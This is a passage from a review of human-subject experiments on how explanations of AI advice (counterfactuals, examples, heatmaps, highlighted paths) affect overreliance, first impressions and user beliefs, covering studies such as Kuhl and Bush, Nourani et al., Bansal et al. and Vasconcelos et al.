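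This result is tentative because Cau and Spano ran the analysis after seeing the main results. With about 48 people per condition, it also rests on only roughly 144 decisions made with wrong advice for each kind of explanation. The comparison appears to be with people who had no AI, and it would be surprising if wrong advice with a counterfactual led to better decisions than no advice. When Cau and Spano compared overall accuracy directly, they found no significant difference between any of the conditions.

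Unlike Naiseh's clinicians, participants found the counterfactuals (tables with three altered loan applications) harder to understand than the feature scores. The loan experiment therefore somewhat supports the idea that an explanation can help people even if they don't find it especially clear. One participant called the counterfactuals useful for "going through scenarios", the kind of comparison Lee and Chew hoped to encourage.

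### A biased hiring assistant

*When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) tested whether counterfactual explanations affect the decisions people make once they no longer have the AI. Participants acted as hiring managers and chose one candidate from each of 60 pairs. They made the first 20 choices alone, the next 20 with an AI assistant and the last 20 alone. Each profile had a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills.

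Whenever a man competed with a woman, the assistant recommended the man to half of the participants and the woman to the other half, regardless of the candidates' scores. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a counterfactual, such as a statement that the assistant would have chosen candidate B if her education score had been higher.

These counterfactuals were false. The assistant chose between men and women by gender alone, so a higher education score would not have changed its recommendation. The true counterfactual was that the assistant would have chosen candidate B if she had been a man. The experiment therefore tested plausible but false explanations for a biased decision, and its results may not apply to counterfactuals that accurately describe a model.

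Of the 294 people whose data passed the quality checks, only 8 mentioned systematic bias when asked whether they had noticed anything about the AI. The question was optional and did not mention gender, so a few more may have noticed without writing it down. But 14 of the 20 pairs that people judged with the assistant included a man and a woman, and the assistant favoured the same gender in all 14. People who judge recommendations one at a time can easily miss a pattern like this, even when each recommendation comes with a reason.

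When the candidates were similarly qualified, participants followed the assistant's recommendation about 70% of the time. Counterfactuals did not significantly change this rate (p = 0.12) or how much participants trusted the assistant. The 70% shows that the assistant influenced participants, who would otherwise have chosen the recommended candidate about half the time on average. It doesn't measure how often they accepted wrong advice, because choosing either of two similarly qualified candidates isn't an error in itself.

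In the last 20 choices, people who had seen only recommendations shifted from their initial choices towards the gender the assistant had favoured, while those who had also seen counterfactuals shifted away from it. This difference was unexpected and statistically significant (p = 0.003).

Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked reactance, an urge to push back against influence, perhaps because people sensed the bias without being fully aware of it. Alternatively, the counterfactuals may simply have changed how people saw the rejected candidates. Someone who repeatedly reads that a woman would have got the job with one better score may come to think of women as strong candidates who narrowly missed out.

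The reversal needs replication before anyone builds on it. Kuhl and Bush had predicted that people would adopt the assistant's bias, and the analysis covers only the 130 participants who saw equally qualified candidates both before and after using the assistant, with 31 to 37 people in each group. The significant result shows that the groups shifted differently, but not that people who saw counterfactuals would reliably reverse the bias.

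Even if the reversal is real, it is not clearly an improvement. A manager who starts to favour women because an assistant favoured men has not learned to judge candidates on their qualifications. The result suggests that advice can affect people after it stops, so experiments that measure only whether people accept each recommendation may miss some of an explanation's effects.

### Can examples reveal a poor match?

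An example-based explanation could expose a wrong output if the user notices that the example doesn't resemble her case. How likely this is depends partly on how the system chooses examples. If the prediction is wrong, a prototype of the predicted class may look different from the user's case. A nearest neighbour is a past case selected for its resemblance to the current one, so it will usually look like a good match even when the output is wrong, unless the data contain no similar cases.

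Prototypes have not clearly shown this benefit. In the chest X-ray experiment, doctors who saw them did about as badly when the advice was wrong as doctors who saw boxes.

Results for explanations that show similar past cases are mixed. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen et al., 2023) compared such examples with feature scores. According to Cau and Spano's summary of the income-prediction task, people with examples were more accurate than people with no AI, but only when the AI's prediction was correct. When it was wrong, feature scores tended to increase overreliance. Examples therefore look safer than feature scores, but these results don't show that they help people catch the AI's mistakes.

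By contrast, in an earlier stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues, people relied more on a confident but wrong AI when they saw examples than when they saw feature scores or rules, according to Cau and Spano. But Kuhl and Bush cite work by Humer and colleagues as evidence that nearest-neighbour examples help people learn when to trust an AI and when to question it.

People in the loan experiment had a fairly good chance to notice poor matches, because the interface displayed the three most similar past applications and highlighted every value that differed from the current one. The examples still had no measurable effect on accuracy, reliance or how difficult people found the task. The counterfactual display looked nearly the same, with three alternative applications and the differences highlighted. If counterfactuals did help people reject wrong advice, it was probably because they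 always showed applications with the opposite outcome, whereas similar applications often share the same outcome.

Cau and Spano had expected people to treat the examples as a vote, following the most common outcome among the three instead of studying each application. This could easily increase overreliance, because if the AI rejects an application and also rejected the three most similar ones, its decision looks consistent, but it may have made the same mistake in all four cases.

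People could not check for this, because the interface showed the AI's prediction for each past application but not the actual outcome. If it had shown the outcomes, they could have seen, for example, that the AI had wrongly rejected two of the three similar applicants, which would have been a much better reason to overrule it than a small difference in income. Some participants liked how quickly they could compare applications, while others said that the explanations lacked detail and were hard to trust fully.

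Real outcomes would not help if the system chose the wrong cases. If it had no record that the patient was due to have a platelet transfusion, it might show three patients with equally low platelet counts who all bled badly after chemotherapy. The clinician can recognise the poor match only if she knows about the planned transfusion and can see that the other three patients did not have one.

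## Experiments on first impressions and overconfidence

Most of the experiments so far looked at how people respond to individual recommendations. But someone who uses a system for an hour also sees it succeed and fail, and the order of those successes and failures could affect how closely she checks it afterwards. Explanations might correct a misleading first impression by showing what the system does well and badly, but they might also make her more confident in a wrong idea of how it works.

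### Checking kitchen rules against cooking videos

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested both possibilities with 110 university students. Each student helped an imaginary restaurant owner check 30 cooking videos to see whether her staff had followed nine kitchen rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. To check a rule, a student searched for a combination of an action, an object and a location, and the system sorted the videos into matches and non-matches. Students could also watch any video themselves.

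The system was a real model that recognised some things reliably, such as carrots, but not others, such as pineapples. Four of the nine rules depended on things it recognised well, four depended on things it recognised badly, and one was an attention check. Fifty-seven students first received the rules that showed the system's strengths, and the other 53 first received the rules that showed its weaknesses.

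About half of each group also saw local explanations. When these students opened a video, the system marked the segments it had used to reach its answer. For each segment, it listed the three combinations it rated most likely and its confidence in each detected item.

Afterwards, the students estimated how accurately the system detected particular items. They also looked at 12 video frames, predicted whether the system would report a match for a given search, and rated their confidence in each prediction as low or high.

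| Measure | Effect of seeing weaknesses first | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the kitchen rules | Fewer | None found |
| Time taken | None found | None found |
| Searches per rule | None found | Fewer |
| Estimated accuracy on items the system detected well | Too low | None found |
| Estimated accuracy on items it detected badly | None found | None found |
| Correct predictions of its output | None found | None found |
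| Confidence in those predictions | Lower, but only without explanations | Higher, but only when weaknesses came first |

Students who saw the system's strengths first made more errors on the rules than those who saw its weaknesses first (F(1,106) = 6.55, p < 0.05). The difference, estimated from the F statistic, is about half a standard deviation. Nourani and colleagues interpret this as automation bias because they think a good first impression led students to rely on the system even when it was wrong. Students who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves but underestimated the system where it performed well.

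Explanations had no significant effect on errors in either order. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on the first-impression problem. With about 27 students in each of the four groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if explanations changed the gap between the two orders by about one standard deviation, which is twice the average gap.

Nourani, Roy and colleagues reported the same experiment again in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (2022) and added a general model of how past experience shapes the use of AI. They concluded that explanations reduced overreliance among students who saw the AI's strengths first and helped them form more accurate mental models. The results don't support this, since explanations did not significantly reduce errors or improve accuracy estimates or predictions in either order.

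### More confidence without better predictions

Students with explanations predicted the system's output correctly 59.9% of the time, and those without explanations 60.1%. Chance accuracy is about 50%, so both groups got roughly one more answer right out of 12 than they would have by guessing. The margin of error on the difference is about 5 percentage points either way, so a large benefit from explanations is unlikely.

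Students given explanations were significantly more confident in their predictions of what the system would do (F(1,106) = 4.12, p < 0.05), but their predictions were no better. This is good evidence of a false feeling of understanding, because someone who understands a system better should predict it better.

We can't tell from this how overconfident the students were overall, because "high confidence" doesn't correspond to any particular probability of being right. But we can still compare the groups. If two groups are equally accurate and one is more confident, its extra confidence isn't justified by better predictions.

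The increase was significant only among students who had seen the system's weaknesses first. Without explanations, these students were less sure of their predictions than students who had seen its strengths first. Some doubt was appropriate, since everyone predicted badly. The explanations seem to have removed that doubt without improving the predictions.

However, this false confidence did not visibly lead to automation bias. Students who saw weaknesses first made fewer errors on the rules whether or not they had explanations. The experiment therefore supports the claim that explanations can create a feeling of understanding, but not that this feeling makes people accept more wrong outputs.

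Students with explanations also ran fewer searches per rule (F(1,106) = 4.94, p < 0.05). They may have checked less because they felt they understood the system. Or they may have needed fewer searches, because the explanations listed several combinations for each video segment and a student could learn from one explanation what would otherwise have taken several searches. Nourani and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that explanations made students more efficient. Errors and time were about the same, so either account is possible.

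### Was it automation bias?

Nourani and colleagues counted students' wrong answers about the rules, which could result from accepting a false match, choosing the wrong search or misreading the rule. The experiment did not measure how often students accepted a wrong output, so automation bias is an inference from the pattern of errors.

Tiredness could produce the same pattern. Students who saw strengths first reached the hardest rules at the end of the task, when they may have been tired or in a hurry, while the other students were still fresh when they dealt with those rules. To separate the effect of tiredness or haste from that of a first impression, an experimenter could give everyone the same final set of rules and vary only what came before.

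Students who saw the system's strengths first also reported using the explanations more, which Nourani and colleagues cite as further evidence of overreliance. But the analysis treats three ratings from each of 54 students as if they came from 162 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Greater use of explanations also doesn't explain the extra errors well, because students without explanations showed no clearly different pattern.

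Most searches produced a short list of matches, which students could check quickly, and a long list of non-matches. Students would have had to watch many videos to find a match that the system had missed. Nourani and colleagues suspect that this is why neither order nor explanations affected students' estimates of the system's weaknesses. Failing to notice a missed match resembles an omission error.

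The experiment also tested only local explanations, in a single session of about 20 minutes. Nourani and colleagues suggest showing users a global explanation of a system before they see individual outputs, which might give them a more balanced first impression, but they did not test this.

### Do first impressions matter in other experiments?

An earlier experiment by Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) suggests that early mistakes can have a lasting effect on experts' trust. In a simulated classification task, as Nourani and colleagues summarise it, people who knew the subject trusted the system significantly less after a bad first impression, while novices adjusted their trust to what they saw later. This supports the idea that the order in which people see a system's mistakes affects their trust, but the experts risked relying too little on a system that might later prove useful.

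Two experiments by other researchers also suggest that the order of a system's errors matters. Nourani and colleagues report that Kim, Yang and Zhang found that early errors reduced reliance, while later errors reduced it only temporarily. Tolmeijer and colleagues followed people over three sessions in six days and found that first impressions could carry over from one session to the next, especially when the system was often wrong. Their system gave no explanations, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on them.

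*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) found a much weaker effect in two experiments with 713 people. The paper concerns systems that learn from users' corrections to their explanations. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a box supposedly marked the face that an image classifier had detected. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The classifier was fictitious, so the experimenters could control when it made mistakes.

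In the experiment on order within a session, 359 people judged the same 40 photographs, and 60% of the boxes were correct overall. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%.

Pesenti and colleagues measured agreement as the share of the classifier's box that the participant's final box still covered. The order in which people saw the classifier's mistakes affected agreement only for wrong boxes on hard photographs, where it was 0.19 for people who saw most of the mistakes early and 0.24 for the other two groups.

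The difference of 0.05 is somewhat larger than it looks. Half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face, so someone who corrected every box perfectly would still score about 0.125. Agreement exceeded that minimum by roughly 0.065 for people who saw the mistakes early and 0.115 for the others. On easy photographs, every group scored between 0.13 and 0.15, which suggests that people corrected nearly all the wrong boxes, so order could make little difference.

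This partly supports the kitchen experiment, since early mistakes seem to have made people more careful when the right answer was hard to see. But early successes did not appear to create extra overreliance: people who saw the classifier do well early agreed with its wrong boxes no more than people whose classifier was equally accurate throughout. The groups also rated the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically (p = 0.909), so a questionnaire would not have revealed the effect.

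Pesenti and colleagues then tested whether impressions carry over between sessions. Another 354 people completed one session with a classifier that was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. The experimenters said they were updating the classifier from users' feedback, and everyone then completed the same second session, in which the classifier was right 60% of the time. Overall agreement in that session was between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three groups.

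Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may have reset their expectations because they thought the model had changed. The experiment can't confirm this, because nobody did two sessions without hearing about an update. Everyone in both experiments saw the boxes that served as explanations, so neither experiment shows whether explanations strengthen or weaken a first impression.

### Telling people about a model's limits

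A designer might try to create a better first impression by showing people a model's limits before they use it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK who judged an AI that classified skin lesions as melanoma or harmless moles. For each of 15 lesions, participants saw the AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable its prediction was likely to be, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction.

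During the introduction, one group received no example predictions. Other groups saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones or one of each. A final group saw one of each and also learned that blurring, rotating or brightening an image of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's output.

Whether the examples were positive or negative made no difference to how much people trusted the AI or how well their trust matched its performance. This is evidence against a simple first-impression effect, but the negative examples were only low-confidence predictions. Participants did not see the AI make an obvious mistake, whereas students in the kitchen experiment could. An AI that shows low confidence may even make a good impression.

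People who were warned about the limits gave different case-by-case ratings from people who saw no examples, but their ratings on a general trust questionnaire did not differ. These groups also differed in whether they saw examples, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the warning. Ventura and colleagues found no significant difference between people who were warned and people who saw the same mix of examples without the warning, which is the fairer comparison.

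Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. This isn't surprising, because participants never learned which predictions were right. They could only look for signs of a bad prediction, such as a low reliability score.

Ventura and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of cases. On average, the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well people calibrated their trust from case to case, and the introduction added about 3%.

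Much of that 31% could be an artefact of the measure. Ventura and colleagues defined calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance on the cases in her set. Someone who gave every prediction a trust rating of 70 would be 5 points off if the AI was right 75% of the time in her set, and 15 points off if it was right 55%. The set would seem to affect her calibration even if she paid no attention to it. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

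Participants also did not have to follow or reject any of the predictions, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have reduced automation bias.

### Wrong scores that surprise people

An unexpected output could prompt a user to look more closely and find a mistake. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) expected explanations to help in this way. They asked 218 people to read the CVs of six applicants for an insurance and finance clerk job and rate each applicant's fit from 0% to 100%. An AI gave accurate scores for three applicants and scores 40% too low for the other three.

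Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had affected the score. For the inaccurate scores, the experimenters made the bars too negative as well. In one case, the chart showed an applicant's final grade as a strong disadvantage although the CV showed that it was above average, so participants could have noticed the error by comparing the two.

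Participants found the AI's inaccurate scores more surprising than its accurate ones, rating their unexpectedness at 3.36 out of 5 against 2.74. When they were more surprised, they also moved further from the AI's score. But explanations did not make the inaccurate scores any more surprising, even though the explanations showed the faulty reasoning.

The explanations did make people feel they understood the AI better, raising the average rating from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5. People with explanations also stayed closer to the inaccurate scores, by about a third of a standard deviation, while explanations made no clear difference for the accurate ones. This goes further than the kitchen experiment, because the same explanations increased both felt understanding and the influence of wrong outputs.

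This still doesn't show that a feeling of understanding kept people close to the wrong scores, because Hunsicker and colleagues did not test whether those who felt they understood most also stayed closest to those scores. The researchers suggest that the mere presence of an explanation may have persuaded people instead. If so, it did not work by making the AI seem more competent or trustworthy in general, since explanations had almost no relationship with either rating.

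The result on wrong scores came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the key interaction, but the reported F statistic of 7.40 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007, which is still fairly strong evidence but weaker than reported.

Hunsicker and colleagues showed participants the accurate and inaccurate scores in separate blocks, but randomised the order of the blocks to prevent it from affecting the results, so the experiment does not test first impressions. Most people did not simply accept the inaccurate scores. On average, participants moved about 27 points away from them, compared with 15 points for the accurate scores, so the explanations reduced people's corrections but did not eliminate them.

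### Beliefs that outlast the AI

Explanations can also change what people believe about the subject itself. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) measured this in an investment game with 607 people. For each borrower, participants could keep 10 units of money or invest them, receiving 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had already decided whether to repay.

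Participants saw 10 traits of each borrower, including how competitive, patient and agreeable they were. They first made 10 decisions alone. They then made 20 decisions about new borrowers with an AI's predictions, and some also saw LIME scores for each trait. Finally, the experimenters showed them the original 10 borrowers again, without the AI and without telling them that these were repeats.

The LIME scores indicated that competitive borrowers were less likely to repay and patient ones more likely. When people who had seen these scores judged the original borrowers again, they gave competitiveness 149% more weight and patience 59% more. People who had seen only the predictions showed no significant lasting change.

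Explanations that contradicted people's beliefs had a weaker effect. Participants initially relied most on agreeableness, but the scores showed that it hardly affected the AI's output. They relied on it less while they could see the explanations, then went back to relying on it as before.

The explanations also made people's decisions worse.

| Share of decisions that earned the most money | Before the AI | With the AI | After the AI |
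|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The problem arose mainly with the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, people who saw explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only predictions. Refusing was usually a mistake. The AI's prediction already accounted for competitiveness, so people who marked a borrower down for it again were in effect counting it twice.

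This is underreliance, the opposite of automation bias. People trusted one of the AI's reasons more than its conclusion. Researchers who measured only how often people followed the AI might have mistaken the lower agreement for healthy scepticism.

Bauer and colleagues then measured beliefs more directly among 153 real-estate experts, who estimated the price per square metre of German apartments. Before and after the main task, the experts stated how much they thought the location, a balcony and the district's share of Green voters raised or lowered the price. Their beliefs changed by an average of €299 when they saw an AI's predictions with SHAP scores, compared with €165 when they saw predictions alone and €166 when they had no AI.

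Bauer and colleagues model the new belief as a mixture of the old belief and the explanation:

$$B_{\text{after}} = a\,B_{\text{before}} + (1-a)\,E$$

Here $B_{\text{before}}$ and $B_{\text{after}}$ are the expert's beliefs about how much a feature is worth, $E$ is the value in the explanation, and $a$ is the weight she gives her old belief. If $a$ is 0.75, an expert who thinks a balcony adds €200 and sees an explanation that puts it at €600 will move to €300. Explanations were estimated to shift about 25 percentage points of weight from the old belief to the value in the explanation.

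The shift was about 50% stronger when the explanation matched the expert's belief about whether the feature raised or lowered the price. Bauer and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it fits existing beliefs. A match made no significant difference for beliefs that experts held with little confidence.

Bauer and colleagues did not vary the order in which people saw the AI succeed or fail, so their experiments did not test the first-impression effect. But confirmation bias could help explain why a first impression lasts. A user who decides early on that a system is good at some task may accept explanations that fit this view and discount those that should worry her.

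Bauer and colleagues also report that the changed beliefs affected decisions in related settings. After learning about prices in Frankfurt and Cologne, the experts priced an apartment in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different market. Similarly, a clinician who learned a misleading rule from a system's explanations might keep applying it to other patients after the hospital replaced the system.

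## Experiments that vary what an explanation says and how easily it can be checked

In the experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, bar charts kept people closer to an AI's wrong scores. The cause could have been what the charts showed or simply the presence of an explanation. Experimenters can separate these possibilities by changing one property of an explanation at a time. They have varied whether it has real content, whether it supports one answer or two, whether it is factually correct and how hard it is to check.

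### Explanations without real content

In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested the idea that people take any explanation as a sign of competence. They used placebo explanations, which sound like reasons but contain no information. These raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real explanations did, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues. Vasconcelos and colleagues compare this to an older finding that people are more likely to let someone use a photocopier if the request includes "because I have to make copies".

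*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) looked at behaviour as well as trust. The researchers tested what they call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but have nothing to do with how the AI reached its answer. Eighty people used the lyrics and a 20-second clip to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last. They then saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers. Half of them also saw a reason for each prediction. The researchers produced these reasons by picking a line of the lyrics at random and having ChatGPT explain why it pointed to a winner or a loser. The predictions were simulated and were right half the time.

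When the AI contradicted a correct guess, people switched to the wrong answer 9% of the time without explanations and 7% of the time with them. The bogus explanations did not visibly increase overreliance, but the experiment was unlikely to detect an increase. Only 17 of the 80 people changed any answer, perhaps because everyone had already committed to one. By chance, the group with explanations had also done better alone (70% correct against 63%), which gave them less reason to switch. Among the 31 people who filled in a trust questionnaire, those who had seen explanations reported slightly more trust, although their group followed the AI no more often. None of these differences in switching or trust was statistically significant.

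People were not good at spotting that the explanations were bogus. The AI was supposedly given only the artist, the country and the lyrics, yet some explanations included praise for the singer's delivery or the song's tempo. None of the 23 people who commented on the explanations pointed this out, and most found them plausible.

### Reasons for one answer or for two

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether people rely on an AI more sensibly when they see reasons for its second-best answer as well as for the one it recommends.

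Bansal and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments used an AI much better than the people it advised, so people could become more accurate just by trusting it more. In one, people spotted fake reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. People who judged reviews earned an extra bonus only if they scored above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

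Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 workers and had about 100 in each condition. Some worked alone, and the rest saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, with or without an explanation. For the reviews, one-sided explanations highlighted the words that most supported the recommended answer, and two-sided ones also highlighted words supporting the other answer in a different colour. For the law questions, the researchers wrote short arguments for the answers.

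On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw one-sided explanations. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). One-sided explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy in the other two tasks either.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, one-sided explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of its correctness".

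Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people were about 5% more accurate with one-sided explanations than with confidence alone. Most of the AI's mistakes in this task were easy to spot, and people learned after each review whether their answer was right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI less after seeing several obvious mistakes, however convincing its explanations were.

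In a pilot experiment with 150 workers on the beer reviews, two-sided explanations did less harm than one-sided ones when the AI was wrong, but they also helped less when it was right. In the main experiment, the two kinds led to about the same overall accuracy in all three tasks. The pilot result suggests that explanations persuade people partly because they are one-sided, not only because they are present, since adding reasons for the other answer weakened their effect.

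Bansal and colleagues then tried to combine the advantages of one-sided and two-sided explanations with an adaptive explanation, which was one-sided when the AI's confidence was high and two-sided when it was low. People agreed with the AI less when its confidence was low, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

Agreeing less with the AI was not enough to make people more accurate, because the AI was usually right even when it was unsure. It was unsure about 25 of the 50 reviews, and it was right about 18 of these and wrong about 7. If two-sided explanations made people reject 10% more of this advice, whether right or wrong, people would correct 0.7 mistakes on average but introduce 1.8 new ones. To gain overall, they would have to start rejecting a much larger share of the wrong advice than of the right advice. The other 25 reviews left little room for improvement, since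 the AI was wrong about only one of them.

For the reviews, one of the researchers picked a short, convincing phrase by hand to explain each answer. People liked these adaptive explanations more than the AI-generated ones, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

### Accurate explanations of wrong advice

An explanation can be factually correct even if the advice is wrong. For example, an AI may accurately describe a shadow on a lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters among 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists.

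For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. Everyone read 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: no explanation, a heatmap, a written explanation, and both. The suggestions and explanations came from a real model that had learned to write from radiology reports. The researchers chose cases so that the suggestions were right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained, from 1 to 7.

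Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions across all the X-rays. But when the advice was wrong, people given written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people given heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than people given both.

Kayser and colleagues conclude that written explanations lead to overreliance. The more important comparison is with no explanation, and the clearest harm in that comparison came from wrong advice with a relatively accurate explanation. People were 10.1 points more likely to agree with such advice when they saw the written explanation than when they saw none. This is consistent with the idea that accurate details make a wrong conclusion more believable. But the AI was wrong about only about 24 X-rays, and even fewer of these had relatively accurate explanations, so a few unusual images could have strongly affected the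 result.

When the AI's advice was correct but its explanation was poor, people also accepted the advice more often with written explanations than with heatmaps, which made them 6.6 points more accurate. People with written explanations seem to have been more willing to agree with the AI in general, and less sensitive to the explanation's quality.

Combining the two formats worked best when the explanation's quality matched the advice, with correct advice getting a relatively accurate explanation or wrong advice a relatively inaccurate one. In these cases, accuracy works out at about 84% with both formats, 79% with heatmaps alone, 77% with text alone and 77% with no explanation. A hospital can't count on this benefit, because it can't know in advance which explanations will match the advice. Some of the experiment's results were no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons,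 but the benefit of combined explanations in matching cases remained.

People spent an average of 36.0 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap and 42.8 with text. The extra time suggests that they did read the text, so skipping it may not be why they caught fewer mistakes with text than with heatmaps. On average, they ranked the text explanations first and the heatmaps last. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both were equally accurate.

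Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, argue that good explanations of wrong answers are dangerous. Their 136 online participants each checked eight answers to questions about short passages of text, and half of the answers were wrong. Depending on the condition, participants saw words highlighted by an algorithm or another person, an explanation written by ChatGPT or another person, a sentence from the passage, or no explanation.

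People accepted 515 of the 544 right answers (95%) and 261 of the 544 wrong ones (48%), although the passage contained everything they needed to check the answers. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. Across the explanation conditions, people judged 73% of the answers correctly, compared with 76% without an explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

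The claim about good explanations rests mainly on correlations. People who trusted the AI more tended to be less accurate (r = −0.38), as did people who found the explanations more helpful (r = −0.26). Pafla and colleagues suggest that trust and helpful explanations led people to accept wrong answers. But accepting wrong answers could also have led people to trust the AI more, because they rated their trust after judging all the answers and never learned which ones were wrong. Someone who had missed all four of the AI's mistakes would naturally conclude that it was reliable.

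Pafla and colleagues speculate that poor highlights prompted people to check more carefully, and one comparison between conditions is consistent with this. People rated the highlights from an algorithm called integrated gradients as the least helpful, but they scored 81% with them, against 72% with highlights chosen by other people. However, people with no highlights scored 79%, so the better-looking highlights may have done harm and the poor ones may have had no effect. With only about 15 people per condition, it is also possible that neither had any effect.

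People rated explanations of right answers as better and more helpful than explanations of wrong ones. But they gave these ratings after deciding whether each answer was right, and someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to rate its explanation highly. The ratings therefore may not show that people could tell the explanations apart.

### A cost-benefit model of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues produced the main evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance. They argue that accepting an AI's answer is a choice among strategies. A person can accept the answer, solve the problem alone or check the answer, perhaps with the help of an explanation. She picks whichever seems to offer the best balance of benefit and effort, though she may not do so consciously. In simplified notation, the value of strategy $s$ to her is

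$$U(s)=q_s R-c_s$$

where $q_s$ is the chance that the strategy leads to the right answer, $R$ is what a right answer is worth to her and $c_s$ is the cost of the effort. Accepting the answer takes almost no effort and succeeds whenever the AI is right, with probability $p$. Checking is therefore worthwhile compared with accepting if

$$(q_{\text{check}}-p)\,R>c_{\text{check}}$$

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and checking always reveals the right answer. Checking is then worth at most 10 cents of effort when a right answer earns 50 cents, and at most a fifth of a cent when it earns one cent.

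According to this model, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. It should help little when the problem is easy to solve alone or when the explanation is as hard to read as the problem. Worryingly, the model also implies that people would check less as AI improves, unless the stakes rise or checking becomes much easier. For example, if an AI is right 98% of the time, checking a 50-cent answer is worth only one cent of effort.

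### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the model in five experiments with a total of 731 people. Participants identified which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted its route, which ran through a wall when the AI was wrong.

The first experiment, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. Without explanations, people accepted far more wrong answers on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on easy ones (10 by 10). Highlighted paths made no clear difference on either, although the model had predicted a benefit on medium mazes. On hard mazes (50 by 50), the highlighted paths greatly reduced overreliance. An exploratory analysis found that they also raised overall accuracy on hard mazes, so people were not simply rejecting more advice, whether right or wrong.

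The second experiment added 170 people who saw the route as a list of written directions, such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information as the highlighted path but were much harder to follow. People accepted more wrong answers with written directions than with highlighted paths, and about as many as with no explanation.

In the third experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the AI's mistakes more obvious. For 16 people, the path stopped where it hit a wall, while for another 15 it continued in blue after the wall. Nobody who saw the blue paths accepted a wrong answer, but each person saw only about three wrong answers, so the true acceptance rate could be somewhat above zero.

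In the fourth experiment, 114 participants earned one cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward was higher, and highlighted paths again reduced overreliance.

The table shows the estimated effects as reductions in the odds of accepting a wrong answer, assuming the published estimates are on the log-odds scale.

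| Change | Mazes | Odds of accepting a wrong answer divided by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation to highlighted path | Easy | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| No explanation to highlighted path | Medium | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| No explanation to highlighted path | Hard | 5.7 | 2.4 to 16 |
| Written directions to highlighted path | Medium | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16 |
| Written directions to highlighted path | Hard | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13 |
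| No explanation to path that stops at the wall | Hard | 28 | 3.7 to 210 |
| One-cent to 50-cent reward | Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| No explanation to highlighted path (fourth experiment) | Hard | 12 | 5.6 to 29 |

For example, the estimate of 5.7 means that someone who accepts half of the wrong answers on hard mazes without an explanation would accept about 15% of them with a highlighted path.

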